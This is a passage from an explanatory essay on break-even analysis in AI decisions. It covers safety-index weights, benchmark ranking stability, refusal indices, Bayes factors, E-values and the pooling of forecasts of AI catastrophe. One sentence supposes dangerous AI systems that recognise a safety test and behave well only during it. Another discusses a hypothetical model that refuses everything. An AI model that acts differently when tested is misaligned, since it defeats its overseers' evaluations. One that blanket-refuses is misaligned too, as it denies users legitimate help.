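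In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, the analyst instead draws thousands of random sets of weights and counts how often each option comes first. In the table's example, option 2 beats option 1 for 55% of all possible weightings. In the two-company example, company A wins for 57% of them, because it leads whenever the weight on transparency is between 43% and 100%.

These percentages are calculated as if every weighting were equally reasonable, even those that ignore a criterion entirely, so they aren't probabilities that an option is better. If everyone agrees that transparency deserves at least 30% of the weight, A wins for 82% of the remaining weightings. The percentages also depend on the scale, so the rescaling described above lowers A's from 57% to 50%.

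### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on six areas of safety practice. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, though not all graded every area. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores with equal weights of 16.7%.

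It publishes overall scores to two decimal places but only letter grades for the areas. A D is worth 1 point, a D− 0.7 and an F nothing. Four companies near the bottom are close together:

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | D− | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | F | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
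| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D | D− |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

xAI ranks above DeepSeek. Going by the letters, it leads by 0.7 points on risk assessment, 1 on safety frameworks and 0.3 on information sharing, or 2 points in all. DeepSeek leads by 0.7 on current harms. Suppose current harms get a weight *w* and the other five areas share the rest equally. The companies tie when

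(1 − *w*) × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.7 × *w*, so that *w* = 0.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 36%.

DeepSeek overtakes xAI only if the weight on current harms more than doubles, which some people would want. The reviewers criticised xAI in this area partly over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of minors.

The 36% is approximate because letter grades don't give exact scores. xAI's overall score of 0.65 was graded F although a D− is worth 0.7, so each letter seems to cover scores from its own value up to the next grade's. DeepSeek's lead on current harms could therefore be anything up to 1 point. With the published overall scores, the break-even weight is 34% for a lead of 0.7 points and 29% for even the largest possible lead.

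Alibaba Cloud dominates Z.ai on letter grades, with the same grades in five areas and a better one in the sixth, governance. Z.ai still ranks 0.01 points higher because of decimals that the institute doesn't publish. If Alibaba's lead on governance is 0.7 points, raising the weight on governance from 16.7% to 17.8% reverses the order. The two are best treated as tied.

The top of the ranking is much more secure. OpenAI outscores Anthropic only on risk assessment, and both have a C+ there, so its lead is less than 0.4 points. For OpenAI to come first, risk assessment would need at least about 57% of the total weight. Meta, in fourth place, has a lower grade than Anthropic in every area, so it can't overtake Anthropic under any weights.

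Giving the six areas equal weight is itself a choice. They contain between four and ten indicators each, 37 in all. If every indicator counted equally, information sharing would have 27% of the weight and existential safety 11%. The Future of Life Institute let reviewers decide how much each indicator mattered within its area and kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can compute break-even weights for the areas but not for the judgements within them.

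### How stable benchmark rankings are

Developers also compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed that choosing different tasks can change which of two methods looks better. Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) found that the more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more its ranking shifts after changes that should be irrelevant.

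Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how much the weights matter on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that averaged scores on six benchmarks. They re-ranked its 4,576 models under 10,000 random sets of weights. The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights were kept close to equal and in 63% when they were very uneven. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark.

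The 38% is less serious than it sounds, because many entries on leaderboards of this kind are variants of the same few models, so a tiny change can be enough to replace the leader. When Sha and Zhao removed one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. That would matter to a company that advertises first place, but hardly to someone who just needs a good model. When they kept only three benchmarks, chosen to overlap as little as possible, only five of the top ten stayed there. They concluded that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the weights do.

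Overlap between benchmarks can give some abilities unintended extra weight. MMLU-Pro and another of the six benchmarks, BBH, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. An average that gives each benchmark a sixth of the weight therefore gives a third to whatever those two measure. Adding tasks doesn't necessarily help. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking performance, argues that extra tasks make a ranking more stable only if they provide independent evidence, and tasks in the same benchmark often share data sources and design choices.

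*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tests a remedy by adding four exact copies of one benchmark in each trial, which should leave the models' rankings unchanged. Under a simple average of standardised scores, models moved 5.9 places on average. A method that first put the benchmarks on a common scale reduced this to 1.9 places, and one that also gave less weight to benchmarks that resemble each other reduced it to 0.6. This reweighting can make models move more when data are missing. When the copies covered only a quarter of the original scores, models moved 0.76 places with it and 0.68 without it.

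Rankings on several newer benchmarks look more stable. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment-banking work, the ranking stayed fairly steady when the researchers tripled the weight of one category at a time or changed the relative weights of important and minor criteria. *NFTBench* (2026) ranks 15 models on tasks involving digital ownership tokens. The top three were the same under three weightings, and no model moved more than two places when the researchers removed any one of 41 groups of tasks.

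These checks use a few weightings chosen by the benchmark's designers, and a ranking can pass them even if a slightly different weighting would reverse it. *StoreBench* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate where one such reversal occurs. The benchmark tests how well AI agents run an online shop, and gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. With those weights, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.014. Moving 20 percentage points from business results to reliability leaves Gemini 0.011 behind. The gap changes linearly as weight moves between the two, so the models tie when business results have about 59% of the weight.

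First place is less sensitive to the same change in weights, which only reduces DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.032 to 0.028. DeepSeek would still be ahead if all of the weight on business results were moved to reliability.

A developer who can't change the weights may try to change the scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures how hard a ranking is to rig by the smallest number of datasets a model would have to train on to overtake a given rival. The ranking rules it covers include the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over all the datasets. Suppose a rival's mean win rate is 3 percentage points higher over 20 datasets, a total gap of 60 points. If training on a dataset closes at most 25 of those points, the model has to train on at least three datasets to overtake the rival.

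Some leaderboards let users set the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a prototype that recalculates the ranking when users change how much different kinds of prompt count. This helps buyers who know what they need the model for, but it would also let the developer of any of those 23 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard truthfully advertise a weighting under which its model comes first.

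### Minimum scores that no weight can offset

A weighted average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* rates DeepSeek V4 Flash "Good" at 71 out of 100, although its three component scores are 48, 96 and 68 and the same scale calls anything below 50 "Poor". If the other two scores keep equal weights, the 48 would need more than half of the total weight to pull the model below 65, where "Good" begins. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic has a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. Raising the weight of existential safety from a sixth to a half would lower Anthropic's overall grade only to a C.

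Whether a high score should offset a low one depends on what the scores measure. A company with poor documentation and excellent support may serve its customers well. But if a system helps people make biological weapons, its accuracy on other tasks doesn't make up for that, and a user who says so is objecting to averaging the scores at all, whatever the weights.

Refusal tests show the problem in its simplest form. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. The index gives more weight to refusals and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. A hypothetical model that handles 90% of both kinds of request correctly scores 90 out of 100 at any weighting. A model that refuses everything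 scores 100 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, so it beats the first model if refusals carry more than 90% of the weight. Even at a weight of 70%, it scores 70.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them avoids this. In a weighted product, the analyst raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The model that refuses everything gets zero as long as harmless requests have any weight, while the other model still gets 90. But multiplying also changes closer comparisons. Companies A and B tie when transparency has 48% of the weight, compared with 43% when the scores are added. In the four-criterion example from Triantaphyllou and colleagues, option 1 overtakes option 2 with the same scores and weights.

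A weighted product still lets high scores partly offset low ones, as long as every score is above zero. With a minimum score, a system that falls below the pass mark on a critical test fails, however well it does elsewhere. ELECTRE, a method that French researchers introduced in 1966, applies a softer version of this rule to pairs of options. It adds up the weights of the criteria on which the first option is at least as good as the second, and separately checks the criterion on which the first falls furthest behind. If that gap is large enough, ELECTRE does not rank the first option above the second, even if the total weight favors it. As a result, the method sometimes produces a shortlist instead of a single winner.

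Minimum scores have their own drawbacks. A system just under the mark fails and one just over it passes, although the difference may be luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and a system would answer 92% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, it has about a 12% chance of falling short. If it has to pass five such tests, it will fail at least one nearly half the time. A regulator can use longer tests or allow a retest, but retests also give bad systems more chances to pass by luck.

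People who can't agree on weights may not agree on pass marks either. If the AI Safety Index required at least a D for existential safety, three of the nine companies would pass: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If it required a D+, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, and if it required a C−, none would. The break-even value is then a grade instead of a weight, and the disagreement is about which minimum grade to require.

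## How much evidence would change a forecast

A failed safety test, or a company's poor safety grades, can change how likely someone thinks a disaster is. People who start with different probabilities need different amounts of evidence to change their minds about what to do. Break-even analysis can show how much evidence each of them needs, and what probability someone must have started with to reach their conclusion.

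### Evidence that changes a decision

Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by its Bayes factor, as in the earlier example of a person who needed a factor of a little over 4 to support a safety rule. In general,

break-even Bayes factor = odds at the decision threshold ÷ present odds.

Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of an AI disaster is at least 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. The break-even Bayes factor is 999 ÷ 9, or 111, so the sceptic needs evidence at least 111 times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. A worried person who puts the chance at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, so the break-even factor is 3 ÷ 9, or one third. This person will drop the precaution after seeing evidence more than three times as probable if the danger isn't real as if it is.

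To persuade the sceptic, a single test that catches every dangerous system can raise a false alarm for no more than one in 111 safe ones. To reassure the worried person, a test that every safe system passes needs to catch only two thirds of the dangerous ones. But if dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, they will pass almost as often as safe ones, so a pass will not reassure anyone.

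Weaker findings can also add up if they are independent, because their Bayes factors multiply. Seven findings that each double the odds give a combined factor of 128, which is enough for the sceptic. Seven reports of the same incident can't be combined this way, because once the first has appeared, the others are likely to follow whether or not the danger is real.

The factors of 111 and 3 measure how far each person is from the 10% threshold, so the larger one isn't evidence that the sceptic is closed-minded. If the threshold were 1%, the sceptic would need a factor of about 10, and the worried person would need a factor of 33 in the other direction. At a threshold of about 1.8%, both would need a factor of 18. The factors also don't show whose starting probability is better supported, since a figure of 0.1% may be based on years of study or none.

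The asymmetry does affect what each person should expect from new research. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. The sceptic can give at most a 1% chance of ending up at 10% or above, because a 1% chance of reaching 10% already accounts for the sceptic's entire present probability of 0.1%. The worried person can consistently allow up to an 83% chance of ending up at 10% or below. The same study may therefore look well worth funding to the worried person but have little value of information for the sceptic, because it will almost certainly not change the sceptic's decision.

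### What someone must have believed to reject a finding

People who can't agree on a starting probability can ask which one a conclusion requires. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1950, and Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, review the methods that grew out of it. They rearrange the usual formula:

starting odds = final odds ÷ Bayes factor.

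Good's example was an experiment on extrasensory perception, in which someone guesses random digits from 0 to 9. A correct guess has a one-in-ten chance if the person is only guessing and is certain if they really can see the digits, so *n* correct guesses in a row have a Bayes factor of 10 to the power *n*. After three correct guesses, anyone whose starting odds were below 1 to 1,000 can still think extrasensory perception probably doesn't exist. After 20, they would need starting odds below 1 to 100 billion billion to think so, and few people could defend a belief that extreme.

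Suppose an AI system fails a safety test, and the failure has a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of the system being dangerous. Anyone who still puts the probability of danger below 10% must have started below about 0.55%, or odds of 1 to 180. Someone who said 2% last month can't consistently dismiss the result, because a factor of 20 raises 2% to about 29%. They can still argue that the factor is much smaller than 20, but they would have to say why.

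Some statisticians think working backwards is cheating, because people could choose whatever starting belief gives the answer they want. Held and colleagues think the method can avoid this, because people are meant to check the calculated belief against other evidence and, if they can't support it, give up the conclusion that depends on it.

One of the reviewers, Robert Matthews, extended the idea in 2001 to studies that estimate the size of an effect. Suppose a study gives a 95% range from *L* to *U*, with both limits on the same side of zero. The scepticism limit is

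*S* = (*U* − *L*)² ÷ (4 × √(*U* × *L*)).

Someone who was already 95% sure that the true effect lay between −*S* and *S* can see the study and still find it credible, though only barely, that there is no effect.

RECOVERY, a large trial of treatments for Covid-19, found that steroids cut hospital patients' odds of dying by about 41%. On a logarithmic scale, the range was −0.82 to −0.25, so *S* is 0.57² ÷ (4 × √0.205), or 0.18, which corresponds to a 16% cut in the odds. A doctor who was 95% sure beforehand that steroids couldn't cut the odds by more than 16% could therefore remain unconvinced. But that belief is as strong as the evidence from an imaginary earlier trial with 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each of its two groups. Such a trial would have twice as many patients as the real comparison, so the doctor would need a good source for the belief.

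Many findings about AI have no earlier studies to compare them with. For such cases, Leonhard Held proposed a check that uses only the study's own confidence interval. At the usual 5% level, a finding is credible by itself if the interval excludes zero and the limit further from zero is less than 5.8 times the nearer one. The RECOVERY trial passes, with a ratio of 3.3. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 also excludes zero, but it fails because its ratio is 9.

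Reverse-Bayes calculations also help correct a common misreading of statistical tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Many people take this to mean that the finding has only a 5% chance of being false. For a p-value of exactly 0.05, that would be true only if the effect had already been fairly likely before the study, with at most an 11% chance of no effect, or 28% by the most generous method that Held and colleagues compare.

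### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A finding is also weaker evidence if something else could have produced it. Suppose AI companies without outside testing are twice as likely to have a serious incident as companies with it. Careless management might explain the difference, if careless managers both avoid outside testing and cause incidents.

Let *a* be how many times more common careless management is among the untested companies, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of an incident. The most that it can inflate the ratio between the two groups is *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1). If *a* and *b* are equal, they explain the whole of an observed risk ratio *RR* when both are

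*E* = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)).

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced this measure, the E-value, in 2017. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it as the minimum strength that the hidden links need to account for the observed one, after allowing for everything the researchers measured. For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Careless management would have to both be 3.4 times as common among untested companies and multiply the risk of an incident by 3.4.

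The two links don't have to be equally strong. If careless management made incidents ten times as likely, it would need to be only 2.25 times as common among untested companies. A critic with a particular hidden cause in mind should therefore use the formula with *a* and *b* instead of the E-value.

The analyst may also have to convert a study's ratio before calculating the E-value. If the ratio is below 1, the analyst has to invert it. If the study reports an odds ratio and the outcome affects 15% or more of people, the analyst should take the square root of the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 4 then gives an E-value of 3.4. Skipping that step gives 7.5, which makes the finding look much more robust than it is.

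*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) accepts that researchers sometimes misuse the measure. The easiest mistake is to treat a high E-value as proof that there is no hidden cause. The formula contains only the observed ratio, so it can't show whether strong hidden causes exist. Somebody who knows the companies has to judge whether a factor of 3.4 is plausible. The E-value also doesn't account for chance or bad data. If the true ratio could be as low as 1.2, the E-value for that lower limit is only 1.7. The comparison is also misleading if untested companies simply report more of their incidents.

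Without a break-even analysis, researchers often say nothing about unmeasured causes. VanderWeele and Mathur point to a sample of 69 papers from the same journals as papers that had reported E-values. Apparently, 52 of the 69 didn't discuss unmeasured causes at all.

### Combining two groups of forecasters

A government has to act on the forecasts of many people, who may have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular threats and others were superforecasters. They worked in teams for four months, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones.

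Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the median forecast that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

The experts' odds of extinction are about eight times the superforecasters', so evidence with a Bayes factor of 8 would move the median superforecaster to the experts' position. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of argument. They think this would be puzzling if people were carefully updating on each other's evidence, but makes more sense if people look for support for what they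 already believe when no one can soon prove them wrong.

Suppose a government will act if the chance of extinction is at least 1%, and has to decide how much weight to give each group. It needs a pooling rule, which is a way to turn several probabilities into one. The simplest is a weighted average. If the experts get a weight *w* and the superforecasters get the rest, the pooled figure reaches 1% when

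3*w* + 0.38 × (1 − *w*) = 1, so that *w* = 0.62 ÷ 2.62, or about 24%.

Another common rule averages the logarithms of the odds. The natural logarithms are −3.476 for 3%, −5.569 for 0.38% and −4.595 for 1%, so the two sides are equal when

−3.476*w* − 5.569 × (1 − *w*) = −4.595, so that *w* = 0.974 ÷ 2.093, or about 47%.

The experts therefore need almost twice as much weight under this rule. The next table gives their break-even weight for other thresholds.

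| Threshold for action | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 24% | 47% |
| 2% | 62% | 80% |

If every forecaster on this question had the same weight, the 29 experts would have about 25% of the total. The government would then act if it averaged probabilities, which gives 1.03%, but not if it averaged log odds, which gives 0.64%. If the experts as a group had half the weight instead, the government would act under either method, since averaging probabilities gives 1.7% and averaging log odds gives 1.1%.

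### Why the pooling rule matters

The rules differ because an average of probabilities depends mostly on the largest number, while an average of log odds gives every tenfold difference in odds the same weight. If one person says 10% and another says 0.01%, the average probability is about 5%, and it would hardly change if the second person said 0.0001%. Averaging log odds gives 0.33% in the first case and 0.03% in the second.

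Averaging probabilities makes sense when exactly one of several accounts is true and each is weighted by its chance of being the true one. Someone who thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be the group that understands AI risk should use 1.7%. Averaging log odds suits a group whose members are all partly right.

Another advantage of averaging log odds is that forecasters who agree on the Bayes factor of new evidence get the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. With equal weights, evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 raises the tournament's pooled figure to 9.8% in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 13.6% if the groups update first and 14.7% if they pool first.

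Averaging log odds can change a total that forecasters agree on. Suppose two forecasters both put the total risk at 4%, from two causes that can't both happen. One says 2% for each cause, and the other says 0.1% and 3.9%. Averaging the log odds for each cause and adding the resulting probabilities gives about 3.2%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 4%. When a group averages log odds, a forecaster who says exactly 0% also makes the group's forecast 0%, however little weight that forecaster gets.

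The log-odds rule is sensitive to the exact values of very small probabilities, which people find hard to state accurately. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, warns in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. If the superforecasters' median were 0.1% instead of 0.38%, the experts' break-even weight at the 1% threshold would rise from 24% to 31% with averaged probabilities, but from 47% to 67% with averaged log odds.

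No rule is best for every purpose, so a government should choose one before it sees which side of the threshold each rule's result falls on. If both results fall on the same side, the choice doesn't matter.

### Whose record deserves more weight

Past accuracy is an obvious basis for the weights, but nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. For questions about the distant future, the tournament instead rewarded people for predicting others' answers. Those who did this best tended to see less danger. Among the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for five experts and 0.088% for 16 superforecasters, so no weighted average of these two figures would reach 1%. This isn't strong evidence for the lower numbers, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and many of them already knew one another's views.

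*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores short-term forecasts on 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | From superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
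| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of relying on the experts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who initially trusted the groups equally would give the experts over 98% of the weight. But all four were surprising for much the same reason, which is that language models improved faster than expected. If we count them as a single result with a typical ratio of 2.8, the experts get about 74% of the weight. The pooled risk of extinction is then 2.3% if we average the probabilities and 1.8% if we average the log odds.

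Even 74% may be too high. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks. But the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

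Forecasting how fast AI improves is different from forecasting whether it kills everyone. Sceptical teams in the tournament argued that it would be very hard for an AI to reach people in remote places and that the AI would have little reason to try, and high test scores don't refute that argument.

Better information about the speed of AI progress would still have raised the superforecasters' estimates. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar and the institute report, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction overall. The experts' figures were 6% and 2%. The survey worded these questions slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. But assuming such AI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median already meets a 1% threshold, and giving the experts any weight raises the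 pooled figure above it.

The questions that resolve in 2030 could shift the weights sharply towards the experts, but only slightly towards the superforecasters. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, that favours the experts by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, that favours the superforecasters by 99 to 91, a factor of less than 1.1. Humanity's survival until 2030 would shift the weights even less, because the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by then at only 0.02%.

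### What later panels found

The institute has since set up a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these problems.

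*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what has happened since early 2025. Todd, who is on the panel himself, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Expertise did not guarantee a good forecast, though. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem was about 2054.

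Experts and superforecasters now disagree less about what AI will be able to do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it happens this century. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, superforecasters had moved up by 0.39 points in nine months and experts by 0.20, which roughly halved the gap between them. Evidence about AI progress had reduced some of the disagreement that remained after the groups had argued about it.

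These dates are predictions of when most of the panel's members would *agree* that such AI exists, which isn't the same as the probability that it exists by then. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error involving this difference in another question, and the institute corrected its report. Anyone who pools forecasts has to check whether they are combining predictions of what people will say or probabilities that something is true.

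Whether superforecasters or experts forecast more danger depends on the question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70% and the median expert at 62%. A government that will act on a risk of at least 50% would therefore act however it weighted the two groups.

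In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Only one of these can happen, so the right way to combine the two figures is to average them, weighted by the chance of each scenario. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who accepts both figures and would act on a 5% risk should act if the chance of rapid progress is above 37.5%. Evidence about the pace of progress over the next few years is arriving quickly.

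AI systems may soon deserve some of the weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 AI entries rank above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill, for questions drawn from datasets. Like the human forecasters, AI systems have no record on extinction, and they may repeat human forecasters' errors because they learned from what people write. Suppose the government gave an AI system, the tournament's experts and its superforecasters a third of the weight each. If it averaged their probabilities, the pooled risk would stay above 1% even if the AI system forecast 0%. If it averaged their log odds, the pooled risk would fall below 1% if the system forecast anything under about 0.87%.

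## When a break-even value settles a disagreement

A government can pool people's forecasts without changing anyone's mind, but the members of a committee or legislature must agree on something before they can act. Whether a break-even value helps them depends on what they disagree about.

Suppose a pause in AI development would do 5 units of harm, a catastrophe would do 100, and the pause would certainly prevent the catastrophe. The break-even probability is then 5 ÷ 100, or 5%.

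### Different beliefs about the same decision

With a break-even value of 5%, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% and someone who puts it at 40% should both support the pause, so their disagreement about the risk doesn't affect this decision. Someone who puts it at 1% disagrees with them about both the risk and the pause. The break-even value doesn't settle that dispute, but it narrows it to whether the risk is above or below 5%.

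The arithmetic also shows how much each person should mind losing the argument.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost of going ahead | Better choice | Expected loss from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | go ahead | 4 |
| 4% | 4 | go ahead | 1 |
| 6% | 6 | pause | 1 |
| 8% | 8 | pause | 3 |
| 40% | 40 | pause | 35 |

People at 4% and 6% disagree about the pause, but each expects to lose only 1 unit if the other gets their way, so they could reasonably toss a coin. People at 1% and 40% are much further apart, but they may be able to strike a bargain. The person at 1% expects a pause to waste 4 units, and the person at 40% expects it to save 35. If the person at 40% offered a concession worth 10 units on some other matter in exchange for the pause, both would be better off by their own estimates. People at 1% and 8% can't make such a bargain, because one expects to lose 4 units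 from the pause and the other expects to gain only 3.

This assumes that everyone accepts the 5 and the 100. Suppose the person at 40% instead puts the harm from a pause at 50, because they think a hostile country would take the lead. Their break-even probability is then 50%, so they oppose the pause, while the person at 8% supports it despite giving a probability only a fifth as high. If the person at 40% put the harm at 12, both people would support the pause, since each one's probability would be above their own break-even value.

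People can also disagree because their values differ. Someone who cares about future generations might put the loss at 10,000 units instead of 100. The break-even probability then falls to 0.05%, so even a 1% estimate is enough to justify the pause. No discovery about AI would show which valuation of the loss is correct.

A single break-even value can settle a dispute if people are choosing between the same two options, mean the same event and period by "catastrophe", accept the same costs and losses, and have estimates on the same side of that value. Real arguments often fail one of these conditions before anyone discusses probabilities. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak examined debates about AI on a popular podcast and sorted the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Once people agree on definitions, they can solve a break-even calculation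 for a factual or causal input, but people who disagree about moral premises will have different equations to solve.

People who agree on what to do may stop agreeing if the cost changes. The person at 8% supports the pause only while it costs less than 8 units, whereas the person at 40% will support it up to a cost of 40. They could campaign together for a short pause and then disagree about extending it. Their agreement also doesn't show that the pause is right, because they would both be wrong if the true chance were 1%.

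### A decision that doesn't depend on the size of the risk

Sometimes the decision doesn't depend on the disputed probability at all. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where an AI company should find extra computing power, or compute, for safety research. In Gan's starting case, the company uses half of its compute for capability research, which makes its models more powerful, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research. Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research.

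If the compute for safety research comes from customers, they get less service but progress doesn't slow down. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research ends. Gan compares the two sources by how much hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose. Hazard is the monthly chance of catastrophe, added up over the whole period of development.

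In Gan's central example, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, whether customers or capability research should supply compute depends on how much of the total customers would end up with. The two sources are equally good when that share is 63.5%. If customers could use all of the freed compute, their share would be 95%. Taking compute from customers would then remove 0.084 units of hazard per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research, so customers should supply it. If customers could never use more than their present 45%, they would lose less by waiting. Taking compute from research would then remove 0.111 units of hazard per unit of lost service, so research should supply it.

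Now suppose the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. In Gan's model the probability is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard, so *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.29. This divides every hazard in the model by about 4.8. The 0.084 becomes 0.017 and the 0.062 becomes 0.013, but their ratio doesn't change, so the break-even share is still 63.5%. Gan gets that figure at every full-speed probability tested from 5% to 90%.

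This works only if people who give different probabilities disagree just about the overall scale of the danger and agree on what share of it safety research removes. But someone might give a high probability because they think safety research hardly works. If it is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, and the danger without it is unchanged, the break-even share falls to 38.2%. Customers should then supply the compute even if they could never use more than 45%.

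The probability also still affects how much anyone should give up. Gan assumes that customers can lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise get during the period. The best plan that takes compute only from customers then lowers a 75% risk to 51%, a 25% risk to 14% and a 5% risk to 2.6%. The same loss of service lowers the risk by 24 percentage points in the first case and 2.4 in the last. Two people who put the risk at 75% and 5% could therefore agree on who should give up compute for extra safety research but disagree about whether anyone should.

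Gan's calculation moves their argument to other inputs, some of which a regulator could check, unlike a 75% chance of catastrophe. If capability research already uses more than about 64% of the compute, a small cut to it causes little delay, and the extra compute should come from research, however much customers can use. Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went on things other than paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use, so the research share might be below 64%, but an auditor could measure it.

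It is harder to settle how quickly customers' benefit from extra service diminishes. The break-even share is 43% if the benefit diminishes slowly and 240% if it diminishes quickly. A share above 100% means that the compute should always come from research. Gan treats this input as a choice about how to value services, so people who agree on the level of danger may still disagree about where the compute should come from.

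### The Denver police bullet

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed handgun bullet with a hollow-point one. They said the old bullet often failed to stop a wounded person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused much worse injuries. There were public hearings, and both sides brought in ballistics experts.

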